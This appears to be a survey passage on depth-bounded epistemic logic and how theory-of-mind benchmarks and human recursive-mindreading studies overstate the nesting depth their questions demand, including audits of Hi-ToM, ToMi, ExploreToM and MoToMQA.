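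Because β applies to both people, the logic cannot represent someone who reasons deeply and takes into account that the other person does not. The bound that Natasha Alechina and co-authors put on nesting also applies equally to all agents.

### A depth for every agent

In Arthaud and Rinard's depth-bounded epistemic logic, each agent has its own depth, which may differ from world to world. A model has the usual worlds, basic facts and links, and also a whole number d(a, w) for every agent a and world w. The language gains two kinds of basic statement:

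- E_a^n is true at w when d(a, w) = n, so a has depth exactly n. (This E has nothing to do with "everyone knows".)
- P_a^n is true at w when d(a, w) ≥ n, so a has depth at least n.

The truth rule for knowledge gets a second condition:

K_a φ is true at w exactly when d(a, w) ≥ d(φ), and φ is true at every v such that w R_a v.

Suppose that Ann has depth 1, and that in every world she cannot exclude, Ben knows that Carol knows about the party. Ann knows about the party, which takes depth 0, and she knows that Ben knows about it, which takes depth 1. She does not know that Ben knows that Carol knows about it, because that takes depth 2. Like Ann, a language model answering questions about a story needs depth 1 for a question about what Ben knows, and depth 2 for a question about what Ben knows about Carol's knowledge.

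Arthaud and Rinard keep the old operator but write it K_a^∞, so that K_a^∞ φ means a would know φ if a had unlimited depth. The formula K_a^∞ φ ∧ ¬K_a φ therefore describes an agent who has all the information needed to know φ and lacks only the depth. A test of nesting has to isolate this kind of failure.

Agents can also reason about each other's limits. K_a(P_b^5 → K_b p) means that Ann knows that if Ben has depth 5 or more, he knows p. Statements about depth count as basic facts with modal depth 0, so even an agent of depth 0 can know that Ben has depth 5. This is generous, since "Ben can follow five layers" is a statement about Ben's mind. But an agent need not know its own depth. For example, Ann may have depth 2 in the actual world and depth 1 in another world that she cannot exclude.

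"Ann does not know that Ben knows" can now be true either because Ann lacks evidence or because she cannot follow that many levels of nesting. The right answer to a question about a story therefore depends on how many levels its characters can follow, and few stories include that information.

### The axioms that change

Two of the S5 axioms stay the same: what an agent knows is true, and an agent who knows φ and φ → ψ knows ψ. The second needs no extra condition because ψ is part of φ → ψ and so cannot be deeper than φ → ψ. The other principles do need an extra condition.

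| Principle | In S5 | With depth bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection (axiom 4) | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | (K_a φ ∧ P_a^(d(φ)+1)) → K_a(P_a^d(φ) → K_a φ) |
| Negative introspection (axiom 5) | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | (¬K_a φ ∧ P_a^(d(φ)+1)) → K_a ¬K_a φ |
| Generalization, or necessitation | From φ, infer K_a φ | From φ, infer P_a^d(φ) → K_a φ |

Positive introspection requires agent a to have depth d(φ) + 1 because K_a φ is one layer deeper than φ. An agent whose depth is exactly d(φ) can know φ without knowing that it knows φ. Even an agent that meets the condition may be unsure of its own depth. In some world that it cannot exclude, it may be too shallow to know φ, so it can be sure only that, if it is deep enough, it knows φ.

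Negative introspection needs only the condition on depth. An agent with depth d(φ) + 1 has enough depth to know φ, so if it doesn't know φ, then φ must be false in some world it cannot exclude. The agent has the same links in all the worlds it considers possible, so it doesn't know φ in any of them.

Under the new generalization rule, agents know every theorem within their depth, however long its proof, but no theorems beyond it. Arthaud and Rinard prove that these axioms, together with some bookkeeping rules for depths, yield exactly the statements that are true in all depth-bounded models.

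In S5, repeating the same agent adds nothing, but here it requires more depth. "Ann knows that Ann knows that it is raining" requires Ann to have depth 1, just like "Ann knows that Ben knows that it is raining". Questions that repeat an agent could therefore show whether a reasoner has trouble with nested operators in general or only with changes of perspective.

### Why announcements use up depth

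Write [φ]ψ for "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". The ordinary logic of public announcements has the axiom

[φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a[φ]ψ).

On the left, a knows ψ after hearing φ, and this knowledge requires depth d(ψ). On the right, a knows in advance that ψ will be true once someone announces φ. This requires the depth of [φ]ψ, which Arthaud and Rinard define as d(φ) + d(ψ). The two sides match only if hearing φ reduces a's depth by d(φ).

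Each statement someone takes in therefore reduces their remaining depth by the statement's own depth. The father's "at least one of you is muddy" has depth 0, so it reduces no one's depth. "I don't know whether I am muddy" has depth 1, so everyone who takes it in has one level less afterwards.

Arthaud and Rinard's depth-bounded public announcement logic handles agents whose depth is less than d(φ) by making two copies of the model. The unheard copy contains all the old worlds, as if φ had not been announced. The heard copy contains only those in which φ is true. Agents deep enough for φ can tell the copies apart, and their depth falls by d(φ) in the heard copy. Agents too shallow for φ lose no depth, but they cannot tell a world in the heard copy from the same world in the unheard one.

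Suppose that neither Ann nor Ben knows whether the exam is off, and someone announces, "Carol knows that the exam is off." The statement has depth 1, Ann has depth 1, and Ben has depth 0. The heard copy contains only a world where the exam is off. Ann can rule out everything else, so she learns that the exam is off. Ben cannot rule out the unheard copy, which still includes a world where the exam is on, so he doesn't learn that it is off, even though the announcement implies this plain fact.

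Ann's case is also odd, because the announcement uses up her only unit of depth. Afterwards she knows that the exam is off but not that Carol knows it. To know the content of an announcement of depth m afterwards, an agent needs depth 2m beforehand. Agents never regain depth, and an announcement uses up just as much when it contains no news. These consequences come from keeping the ordinary axiom for agents who are deep enough, and Arthaud and Rinard offer no evidence that people or machines reason this way.

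The treatment of shallow agents is more convincing. If every agent knows its own depth, an announcement that is too deep for Ann leaves her knowledge of basic facts unchanged, but her beliefs about others may have to change. If she knew beforehand that Ben did not know p, she can no longer be sure, because Ben may have understood the announcement and learned p from it.

The order of information matters too, as does whether it comes in one announcement or several. In the ordinary logic, one can always merge two successive announcements into one. With a depth limit, an agent of depth 1 takes in the first of two depth-1 announcements and misses the second. If a single depth-2 announcement has the same content, the agent misses all of it.

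### Two simpler versions and their faults

Copying the model is cumbersome, and Arthaud and Rinard also examine two versions that avoid it.

One version deletes worlds as usual and subtracts d(φ) from everyone's depth, even if the result is negative. An agent with negative depth knows nothing, not even that p implies p. Arthaud and Rinard call this amnesia. In the exam example, Ben would drop to depth −1 and forget everything he knew.

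The other version reduces the depth of only those agents who are deep enough for the announcement, and only they cut their links between worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false. This avoids amnesia but leaks knowledge. Suppose there are three muddy children, Alice with depth 2, Bob with depth 1 and Charlie with depth 0, and someone announces that Bob knows that Charlie doesn't know he is muddy. The announcement has depth 2, so Alice can process it but Bob can't. If Alice were clean, Bob could not rule out that he was clean too, in which case Charlie would know he was muddy. Alice therefore concludes that she is muddy. She would reach the same conclusion in both of the worlds that Bob cannot tell apart, so Bob now knows that she knows she is muddy, even though he could not process the announcement she reasoned from.

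With the copied model, Bob cannot rule out that the announcement never happened, so he cannot know what Alice has concluded. This version avoids both faults, but Arthaud and Rinard have only a set of correct axioms for it, not a complete set like the one they have for the version with amnesia.

### How hard the logic is to compute with

Without announcements, limits on depth do not change the complexity. Deciding whether some model makes a given formula true is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, as it is in S5. Checking a formula in a given model is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Both results also hold for the version with amnesia, and the P-completeness result also holds for the version that leaks.

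Copying takes more computation because each announcement can double the number of worlds, so ten announcements can turn 7 worlds into about 7,000. Arthaud and Rinard's method for checking a formula φ in a model M takes time proportional to at most 2^(2|φ|) · ‖M‖, where |φ| is the length of the formula and ‖M‖ is the size of the model. They also prove that this checking problem is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a single world and n agents with depths n + 1 to 2n. It then applies n announcements, all truisms, with depths from 2n down to n + 1. Each announcement uses up one agent's depth in the heard copy and leaves it unchanged in the unheard copy. At the end, the copies cover every combination of agents with and without depth left, and these combinations represent all the ways of making n variables true or false. Another agent, with depth 0, has missed every announcement and cannot rule out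 any combination. Deciding what this agent considers possible therefore means solving a logic puzzle with n variables. The announcements contain no information, so all the difficulty comes from tracking which agents took in which announcements.

This hardly matters for a handful of characters and announcements. Arthaud and Rinard have released a Python library that checks formulas in all three versions, and a tester can use it to compute what a reasoner of a given depth should answer.

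A depth bound can also make an undecidable problem decidable. Epistemic planning is the search for actions that lead to a certain state of knowledge, for example that Ben knows about the party and Ann doesn't know that he does. No algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, therefore limit the planner to reasoning at depth b. The planner can then use smaller models, because a model that matches the original to depth b preserves all reasoning to that depth, as *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (2024) explains. It finds a solution whenever one exists within its bound. The problem is complete for (b + 1)-EXPTIME, so in the worst case each further layer adds another exponential to the running time. Depth adds much more computation here than in the false-belief problem that van de Pol and colleagues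 studied, where the actions are given and the solver only has to work out their effects.

### How much depth the muddy children need

The k muddy children are numbered from 0 to k − 1. To keep things simple, Arthaud and Rinard have children k − 1 down to 1 announce in turn that they don't know whether they are muddy. Does child 0 then know that she is muddy?

She does if

K_0(P_0^(k−1) ∧ K_1(P_1^(k−2) ∧ … K_(k−1) P_(k−1)^0 …)).

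The condition is that child 0 knows that she has depth at least k − 1 and that child 1 knows that he has depth at least k − 2. Child 0 must also know that child 1 knows that child 2 knows the same of herself with k − 3, and so on down to 0. This is sufficient for child 0 to solve the puzzle in all three versions of the logic. For the version with copies, Arthaud and Rinard prove that child 0 cannot solve it with a depth below k − 1. For all the children to solve the puzzle, each needs depth k − 1.

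In an example with k = 3, Alice is child 0, Bob is child 1 and Charlie is child 2. Their depths are 2, 1 and 0, and everyone knows this.

| Stage | Alice's depth | Bob's depth | Charlie's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father has spoken | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Charlie: "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 (misses it) |
| Bob: "I don't know" | 0 | 0 (misses it) | 0 (misses it) |

We write the worlds as before, with Alice's letter first, then Bob's, then Charlie's. The father has removed ccc. Now ccm is the only world where Charlie would know that he was muddy, so his "I don't know" leaves it out of the heard copy. Alice and Bob each use one unit of depth. In cmm, Bob would now know that he was muddy, because ccm is gone, and in cmc he would know it because ccc is gone. His "I don't know" leaves out both worlds. Alice is muddy in all four remaining worlds (mmm, mmc, mcm and mcc). She has no depth left, but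 "I am muddy" has depth 0, so she knows it.

Bob and Charlie never find out that they are muddy. Bob doesn't even take in his own statement, because knowing that he doesn't know takes depth 1 and he has already used his only unit of depth on Charlie's statement. The logic treats "Bob doesn't know" as a true announcement and doesn't explain how Bob could sincerely make it. In the version with amnesia, Bob would end at depth −1 and Charlie at depth −2, and neither would remember that anyone was muddy.

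If Alice has depth 1, she uses it up on Charlie's statement and has none left for Bob's. She therefore cannot exclude the unheard copy in which Bob has said nothing, where cmm is still possible. She answers "I don't know" when she should answer "I am muddy". Depth 1 would have been enough with only two muddy children.

Alice can also fail because Bob's depth is too low. If she again has depth 2 but Bob has depth 0, he misses Charlie's statement, so he would not know that he was muddy even in cmm. His "I don't know" is therefore true in cmm too and doesn't rule it out. Alice follows everything and is right to remain unsure. A tester who assumed that all the children are perfect logicians would mark her answer wrong and underestimate her depth.

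This example also shows that one of the published bounds is loose. The longer version of Arthaud and Rinard's paper adds a necessary condition on the other children, which requires child i to have depth k − 2 − i in certain worlds. For Bob that depth is 0, but he needs depth 1 in cmm.

The theorem also requires child 0 to know that it has depth k − 1, which seems slightly too strong. Suppose there are two children, and Alice has depth 1 if both are muddy (mm) but depth 0 if only Bob is (cm). When both are muddy, she doesn't know her own depth, but she still learns that she is muddy from Bob's "I don't know". She is deep enough in mm to take the statement in, and cm is not in the heard copy because the statement is false there. The problem disappears if all agents know their own depth, which a tester would probably assume anyway.

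### What the logic predicts

Suppose a language model reasons like an agent of depth n that knows its own depth, and the tester's questions give it all the information it needs. Three predictions follow, and any one of them can fail without the others failing.

- There is a sharp cut-off. The model answers questions of depth n reliably, and at depth n + 1 it can only guess. A graph of accuracy against depth should look like a step, and a gradual decline would count against the logic.
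- The model succeeds at every lower depth. P_a^n implies P_a^(n−1), so a model that answers at depth 5 must also answer at depths 3 and 4. Within its depth it must also cope with any amount of ordinary deduction, so a longer chain of plain inferences should not lower its score.
- Every announcement has a cost. If a model can handle questions of depth 4, and the story then includes a public remark of depth 1, it should manage only depth 3 from then on. A remark of the same length about a basic fact should make no difference. An uninformative remark such as "Ben knows that it is either raining or not" should be as costly as an important one, and two remarks of depth 1 should affect a shallow model differently from one remark of depth 2 with the same content.

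The prediction about announcements is what most distinguishes this logic. An awareness set that contains every formula up to depth n also produces a step with no gaps below it, but doesn't explain why an announcement should lower the step. Solaki's account of limited capacities allows for such a drop, but its size would depend on how much effort the announcement takes to process, and a long announcement about plain facts could take a lot of effort too.

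## Working out how much depth a question demands

The modal depth of a question can be higher or lower than the depth needed to answer it. "Am I muddy?" has modal depth 0, but Arthaud and Rinard proved that a child among k muddy children needs depth k − 1 to answer it. A question that nests fifty people's knowledge of a fact someone shouted across a room has modal depth 50 but takes almost no depth to answer. Testers may also credit a respondent who answers correctly with a depth that differs from both. When someone reports that a model reasons at sixth order, the six is usually a label that the test's designers gave the question.

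### Why the wording is a poor guide

Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, write out how one child solves the puzzle. Suppose that Alice and Bob are muddy and Charlie is clean. Alice starts from four premises:

- She knows that Bob knows that at least one child is muddy.
- She knows that Bob knows that Charlie is clean.
- She knows that if she is clean, Bob knows it.
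- She knows that Bob did not know he was muddy when the father first asked.

From here, it takes ten short steps to derive "Alice is muddy". Every premise is about what Bob knows, although the conclusion isn't about anyone's knowledge. The derivation shows that this much depth is enough, but showing that less would not be enough takes a separate proof, like the one Arthaud and Rinard gave for the puzzle.

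With nested questions, testers tend to overestimate an agent's depth because they see only its answer. For example, a tester might ask where Ben thinks Carol thinks the ball is, when the right answer is "the drawer" and the ball is really there. An agent that can't follow beliefs nested that deeply can still answer correctly by saying where the ball is.

What should it take, then, to count as having followed all the layers? Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, first consider a very strict standard, on which the respondent has to entertain every combination of beliefs the situation allows. With A agents, L locations and R levels, they count

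A·L · (A·L − L)^(R−1)

combinations. The innermost or outermost belief can belong to any agent and concern any location, and each further layer can belong to any agent except the one next to it. For two people playing hide-and-seek between two places, this gives 4 combinations at level 1 and 64 at level 5. Wilson and colleagues consider this standard hard to meet and hard to test, and they settle for a more practical one: a respondent who follows only part of the chain should get the answer wrong.

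Many published questions fail even that. Wilson and colleagues took a true-or-false statement that was supposed to require nine levels of reasoning about a shopping trip, from a test by Oesch and Dunbar. They shortened it in sixteen ways, keeping between one and eight levels from the front or from the back. The original statement is false, and so are fourteen of the shortened versions. Someone who gives up after two levels therefore still answers correctly and gets credit for following nine. Similar problems affect more than half of the questions in that test and in another by O'Grady and colleagues.

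### Does the respondent count as a layer?

The nominal order of a question is the number of belief layers in its wording. For a simple belief chain, it equals the modal depth. Hi-ToM, a set of stories by Yufan Wu and colleagues, uses this count. Its orders run from 0, a plain question about where an object is, to 4 (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). Wilson and colleagues also leave the respondent out of the count.

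*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) includes the respondent's own mental state when counting levels. "I think you believe" is second-order because it involves two mental states, the respondent's thought and the other person's belief. The paper's test, MoToMQA, covers levels 2 to 6.

| Statement to judge | Nominal order | Order in Hi-ToM | Order by Street and colleagues' rule |
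|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is in the box | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann thinks the ball is in the box | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann thinks Ben thinks the ball is in the box | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the ball is in the box | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The conversion is easy to get wrong. Street and colleagues equate Hi-ToM's orders 0 to 4 with their own orders 2 to 5, which matches five levels to four. By their own rule, Hi-ToM's order 0 corresponds to their order 1.

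Different ways of counting levels can also make papers appear to disagree about how many levels people can follow. According to *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), most adults manage third-order questions and do much worse from fourth order on. Street and colleagues write that most adults reach at least fifth order. The first count covers only the agents named in the question, while the second also includes the respondent, which accounts for one of the two levels between these claims.

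Subtracting one from a MoToMQA level doesn't always give the nominal order either. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MoToMQA levels count every mental-state verb, including verbs that stand side by side. "Ann thinks that Ben wants tea and that Carol wants coffee" has three such verbs, so it is level 4 with the respondent included. Its modal depth is only 2, because neither "wants" is inside the other.

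### Layers that collapse by logic alone

In S5, repeating an agent adds nothing, even with negations between the operators. K_a K_a p is equivalent to K_a p, and so is ¬K_a ¬K_a p, which means that Ann cannot exclude that she knows p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* explains that any string of "necessarily" and "possibly" in S5 is equivalent to its last member, and the same goes for one agent's "knows" and "cannot exclude". *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (Papai, Kautz and Stefankovic, 2013) relies on the more general fact that, with a single agent, every formula of S5, and of the usual logic of belief, has an equivalent of depth 1, although the equivalent may be much longer. An ideal reasoner therefore never needs a second layer for a question about what Ann knows about her own knowledge, however it is worded.

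With several agents, only some of the nesting disappears. Ding and colleagues call a formula agent-alternating if no operator comes directly inside another operator of the same agent. K_a K_b K_a p qualifies, but K_a K_a p and K_a(K_b K_a p ∧ K_a q) do not. If both introspection axioms hold, every formula has an agent-alternating equivalent, whose depth is a fairer measure than the original's. *Tableaux for epistemic Gödel logic* (2025) uses a count of this kind, modal alternation depth, which ignores repeats of the same agent.

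A tester asking about belief doesn't have to take sides in the dispute about introspection. Ding and colleagues prove that adding both introspection axioms to the basic logic of belief yields no new agent-alternating theorems. For knowledge, the axioms can affect even agent-alternating formulas, but not the narrower class in which no agent appears twice in the same chain. A question such as "does Ann know that Ben knows that Ann knows?" is therefore slightly riskier than one with three different names.

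Common knowledge collapses layers that belong to different agents, as with the shouted fact. A tester can also create it by accident, without any announcement. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of Fagin and colleagues' book, points out that in the muddy children puzzle it is common knowledge that every child knows whether each of the others is muddy. The answer to "Does Alice know that Bob knows whether Charlie is muddy?" is therefore yes simply because the children can see each other, even though the question is worded as a nested one.

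These equivalences hold for ideal agents. With a depth-bounded agent, a wrong answer to a question that repeats a name could still reveal a limit, but a right answer is no evidence that the agent can follow an extra level.

### Counting the events behind an answer

A story can make a question shallower even when no two layers are logically equivalent. You and colleagues measure this with what they call effective order. To find it, the tester first lists every event that gives someone a belief about the thing in question, such as the location of a ball, and notes who learned of the event and who knew that they had. The next step is to cut the belief chain into prefixes. For Ann, Ben and Carol, these are [Ann], [Ann, Ben] and [Ann, Ben, Carol]. For each prefix, the tester then finds the latest event that supports it:

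- An event supports [Ann] if it settles Ann's own belief.
- It supports [Ann, Ben] if Ann observed it and believes that Ben learned of it too.
- It supports [Ann, Ben, Carol] if Ann also believes that Ben believes that Carol learned of it.

If s_j is the latest event that supports the j-th prefix, and the chain has k agents, the effective order is

r = |{s_1, …, s_k}| ≤ k.

In words, it is the number of different events on the list. A question has full effective order if r = k.

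Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol are together and see the ball in the box. Carol leaves, and Ann and Ben see the ball being moved to the basket. Then Ben leaves too, and Ann moves the ball to the drawer. Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carol thinks the ball is?

| Prefix | Latest supporting event | Location |
|---|---|---|
| [Ann] | Ann moves the ball alone | Drawer |
| [Ann, Ben] | Ann and Ben see the move to the basket | Basket |
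| [Ann, Ben, Carol] | All three see the ball in the box | Box |

A different event determines the answer for each of the three prefixes, so the question's effective order is 3. If all three characters had instead watched the last move together, that one event would make the answer "the drawer" for every prefix, and the same question would have an effective order of 1.

Swapping the names in a question can change its effective order. In the story where Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne doesn't notice her, You et al. would represent the move as Sally → Anne. The arrow means that Sally knows what Anne saw, but Anne doesn't know what Sally saw. "Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is?" has effective order 1, because the move determines the answer for both prefixes. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" has effective order 2, because the move determines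 what Anne thinks, but what she thinks Sally thinks was determined earlier, when Sally put the marble in the basket.

### How deep the existing tests go

You and colleagues applied this measure to three tests whose stories come from computer programs. They worked from the programs' records of who did what, so they did not have to interpret the prose. They looked at the highest order each test is said to reach.

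| Test | Questions in the audit | Nominal order | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

The 2.5% for Hi-ToM is three questions out of 120. Another 28 have effective order 3, 63 have order 2, and 26 have order 1. About three quarters of the "fourth-order" questions therefore depend on at most two events, and a model could score about 74% by answering only those correctly.

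ToMi's labels mark 1,448 of its 1,998 questions as "no-ToM", so many of the shallow ones are presumably deliberate controls, which makes the figure for ToMi look less damning. The ExploreToM figure covers only questions about location, which make up roughly a third of the second-order questions in the released sample. You and colleagues also have their own test to offer, HOPTOM, which they designed around effective order. Still, the counts follow directly from the records and the definition, and Hi-ToM's fourth-order label could be justified only under a different definition.

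Layers collapse in three ways. In what You and colleagues call subsumed perspectives, an additional agent saw the same event as the earlier agents, as when all three people watch the last move. In an idle gap, the agents have seen different things, but none of the differences concern the ball. Carol might go out while Ann and Ben chat and nobody touches the ball. With reported mental states, a single remark settles several layers, as when Dan tells Ann and Ben together that the ball is in the drawer, which establishes both what Ann thinks and what she thinks Ben thinks.

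In Hi-ToM, subsumed perspectives account for 54% of the collapsed layers, idle gaps for 33% and reported mental states for 13%. Idle gaps are more common in the other two tests, occurring in 766 of ToMi's 1,275 collapsed questions and 2,881 of ExploreToM's 3,080. This suggests that the programs that write the stories could be improved fairly easily by having them move an object whenever someone leaves the room.

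A respondent may also reach the right answer to a question by answering a shallower one. You and colleagues counted how often the correct answer in Hi-ToM matches either the answer for a shorter prefix or the object's actual final location.

| Nominal order in Hi-ToM | Mean effective order | Full effective order | A shallower answer is also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
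| 3 | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

Both problems get worse as the wording gets deeper. Hi-ToM offers fifteen answer choices, so random guessing yields only about 7%, but a respondent can still get answers right by tracking only one or two layers. Questions are somewhat better when the story's characters make claims to each other, some of them lies. At fourth order, 3 of the 45 questions about such stories have full effective order, compared with none of the other 75.

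The audit also found that some of Hi-ToM's official answers contradict each other. Every question appears twice, in two prompt formats, and for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. At fourth order, this affects 55 of the 120 questions, so someone who gives the same answer to both copies cannot score above 77%, even with perfect reasoning. The contradictions don't affect the effective orders, which You and colleagues computed without using the official answers. In ToMi, the answers that follow from their records match the official ones for all 550 "ToM" questions but only 68.0% of the "no-ToM" ones. They attribute the mismatch to labelling errors that other researchers had already reported.

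### The separate audit of MoToMQA

MoToMQA needed different treatment because people wrote its stories by hand, without any record of events, and its statements concern wishes, intentions and emotions as well as beliefs. You et al. used a language model to identify the event behind each prefix, which makes these numbers less reliable than the others.

| Published level | Nominal order | Mean effective order |
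|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 3 to 4 | 2.00 |

No statement above level 3 has full effective order, and none at any level has an effective order above 3. A good score at level 6 therefore reflects performance on statements with three or four nested layers, which depend on two events on average. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested mental state explicitly, so the respondent only needs to recognize it. Even if the annotating model made a fair number of mistakes, the label "sixth order" would be hard to defend as a measure of depth.

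### What full effective order leaves open

You et al. concede that answers can coincide even when a question has full effective order, and that full effective order doesn't establish the least computation a respondent needs. The ball story, for example, has an effective order of 3. If Ann's last move instead puts the ball back in the box, the prefixes give box, basket and box. There are still three different events, but someone who just looks for the ball gets the right answer.

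Even the original version has a flaw, because a respondent can answer correctly by ignoring Ann and Ben and considering only what Carol thinks. Carol thinks the ball is in the box, where she last saw it, and that is also where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is. Effective order misses this flaw because it looks only at prefixes, which begin with the first name. Wilson and colleagues' method of shortening a chain from both ends would catch it.

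The measure also doesn't count the real situation as a layer. A question about what one person thinks always has effective order 1, even when the belief is true and the respondent can just name the object's real location, as in half of Hi-ToM's first-order questions. But a low effective order doesn't prove that a respondent took a shortcut. When Carol is out of the room and nobody touches the ball, a careful reasoner still has to check that she missed nothing, which may take as much work as answering a question with full effective order.

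The measure also applies only to definite beliefs about a specified fact. You et al. leave out uncertainty, degrees of trust, and beliefs that people infer from indirect clues, which excludes much of ordinary social life. For stories the measure does cover, they recommend reporting effective order next to nominal order, adding control questions with shallower solutions, and varying when the decisive events happen.

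This version of the ball story is much harder to cheat on. The ball starts on the table, and all three people see it go into the box. Carol then goes outside and watches through the window as Ann and Ben move the ball to the basket. Ann and Ben both notice her, but each thinks the other hasn't. Later, Ann moves the ball to the drawer while nobody else is looking.

The correct answer is "the box", because Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the ball is there. A respondent who leaves out any one or two of the three names will wrongly answer "the basket" or "the drawer". Naming the ball's real location or its first location is also wrong. But a respondent can still get the right answer with a shortcut, by naming the last place where all three people saw the ball together.

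## Handwritten stories and the human baseline

Psychologists wrote stories about who thinks what long before anyone tested language models on them. The stories are about offices, marriages and blind dates, and a human writer decides which answers are right. The results are usually summarized as showing that adults can follow four or five levels, though the evidence for this figure is weaker than its popularity suggests. People who say that a model has reached human level often have this figure in mind.

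### A story and its statements

Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall published the classic test in 1998, and researchers have revised it many times. *The lazy mindreader* (Van Duijn, 2016) reprints a story from Rachel Brown's version. Sam needs a tax disc, which showed that a British driver had paid road tax. His colleague Henry sends him to a post office in Elm Street, where a notice on the door gives its new address in Bold Street. By the time Sam gets to Bold Street, the post office has closed. Henry is the office prankster, so Sam asks another colleague, Pete, whether Henry misled him on purpose. Pete thinks this is unlikely because Sam was so anxious about the disc.

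Participants hear the story twice and then judge about twenty statements true or false. Half the statements are about what the characters think or want, and the other half test memory of plain facts.

| Statement | Official answer | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| "Sam wanted to buy a stamp" | False | Nominal order 1 |
| "Henry knew Sam believed he knew where the Post Office was" | True | Nominal order 3 |
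| "The Post Office was closed because it had moved to Bold St" | True | Two facts |
| Sam, who works with Pete and Henry, is new to the area and didn't know where to buy a tax disc (paraphrased) | True | Four facts |

Brown counts the respondent's own mental state as a level, so the two mental statements are at levels 2 and 4. The matching memory statements contain two and four facts. Someone who remembers four facts but fails the level 4 mental statement presumably has trouble following the mental states, not remembering the facts.

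The official answers are open to dispute, however. Brown told participants to choose "false" if the story didn't settle the matter. Van Duijn points out that nothing in the story shows Henry considering what Sam believes, so "false" is a defensible answer to the statement at level 4. Eight of Brown's 25 participants gave that answer, which the test scores as wrong. The story also doesn't establish whether Henry thought that Sam knew he was a prankster, yet the official answer to that statement is "false".

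### Where "four or five levels" comes from

Kinderman and his co-authors gave 77 undergraduates five stories and asked them to choose between pairs of statements. Errors on the mental questions increased only a little until level 5, where they rose sharply. There was no such rise on the memory questions. According to van Duijn, Kinderman's 1998 paper left the respondent out of the count, so the sharp rise came at nominal order 5. Street and colleagues say they took their own numbering, which includes the respondent, from the same paper, which would put the rise at nominal order 4. If van Duijn is right, "four levels" and "five levels" are the same result counted in two ways.

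Stiller and Dunbar (2007), who were mainly interested in friendship, used a similar test and also found a marked drop after four levels. Scores on the mental questions best explained how many people a participant had in their innermost circle of friends, while memory scores best explained the size of the wider circle. This suggests that the test measures something that matters socially, but not necessarily nesting depth, since people who enjoy thinking about others may try harder.

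O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, examined 50 mental and 50 memory questions from this tradition. Thirteen of the mental questions do not form a single chain. One of them, supposedly with four layers, says that Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward but that Edward really wanted to marry Susan, whom Jim would like to have married. This makes three separate claims about what Simon imagined, none with more than two layers. The stories provide no answer to seven of the mental questions. The mental questions are also grammatically harder, with a median of two embedded clauses compared with zero for the memory questions, so grammar may account for some of the errors on the questions with the most layers.

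Van Duijn defends the broken chains on the grounds that real stories link people's perspectives by cause and contrast as well as by stacking them, so a question that does the same may be a better test of whether someone understood the story. That is a good argument if the aim is to measure social understanding, but a question labelled as four levels deep that has only two is no use for measuring depth.

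### Acted and narrated stories

O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories, with questions at nominal orders 1 to 7, and tested 66 students in Edinburgh. Each story had an explicit version, in which a narrator read it to the camera, and an implicit version, in which actors performed it. The questions also came in both forms. For each question, participants watched two short videos and picked the one that fitted the story. Every student saw all four stories, one in each combination of story and question format. They could replay the question videos but could not return to the story once the questions began.

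The students got about 90% of the answers right, with no reliable decline between order 1 and order 7. They did about as well on the mental questions as on the controls, most of which were nested too ("Tim is Sheila's supervisor Mike's boss's PA John's best friend"). An acted story followed by narrated questions was the hardest combination. The students became less confident as the mental questions got deeper. They also replayed the videos of deeper questions more often, except when the questions were both mental and acted. O'Grady and colleagues tentatively conclude that nested reasoning is easy for people in a setting close to its natural one.

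They also argue that their design rules out guesswork. At order 4, for example, participants choose between "Stephen knows" and "Stephen doesn't know", each followed by "that Elaine knows that Bernard feels she doesn't know him well enough to date". They reason that because only the first verb differs, participants have to understand everything after it. But at orders 4, 5 and 6, the right option in all four stories is the one without the extra "doesn't". Someone who always chose the more affirmative sentence would therefore get all twelve of these narrated questions right without hearing the stories. The acted questions don't have this verbal cue, but the result for seven levels is still much less secure than it looks.

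### Blocking the partial answers

Wilson and colleagues showed that part of the chain is often enough to answer the older questions, then wrote new stories that usually require the whole chain. In their first study, 66 people, after exclusions for inattention or odd timing, read two older stories and two new ones. Each story ended with one question of nominal order 5 with seven possible answers, and the text stayed on the screen.

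In one of the older stories, four people are waiting for a job interview. Respondents have to say what Gavin knows that Peter understands that Fiona supposes that Gavin knows that Sophie thinks. The answer is that Gavin should be less condescending, and respondents would reach the same answer however many names they dropped from either end of the chain.

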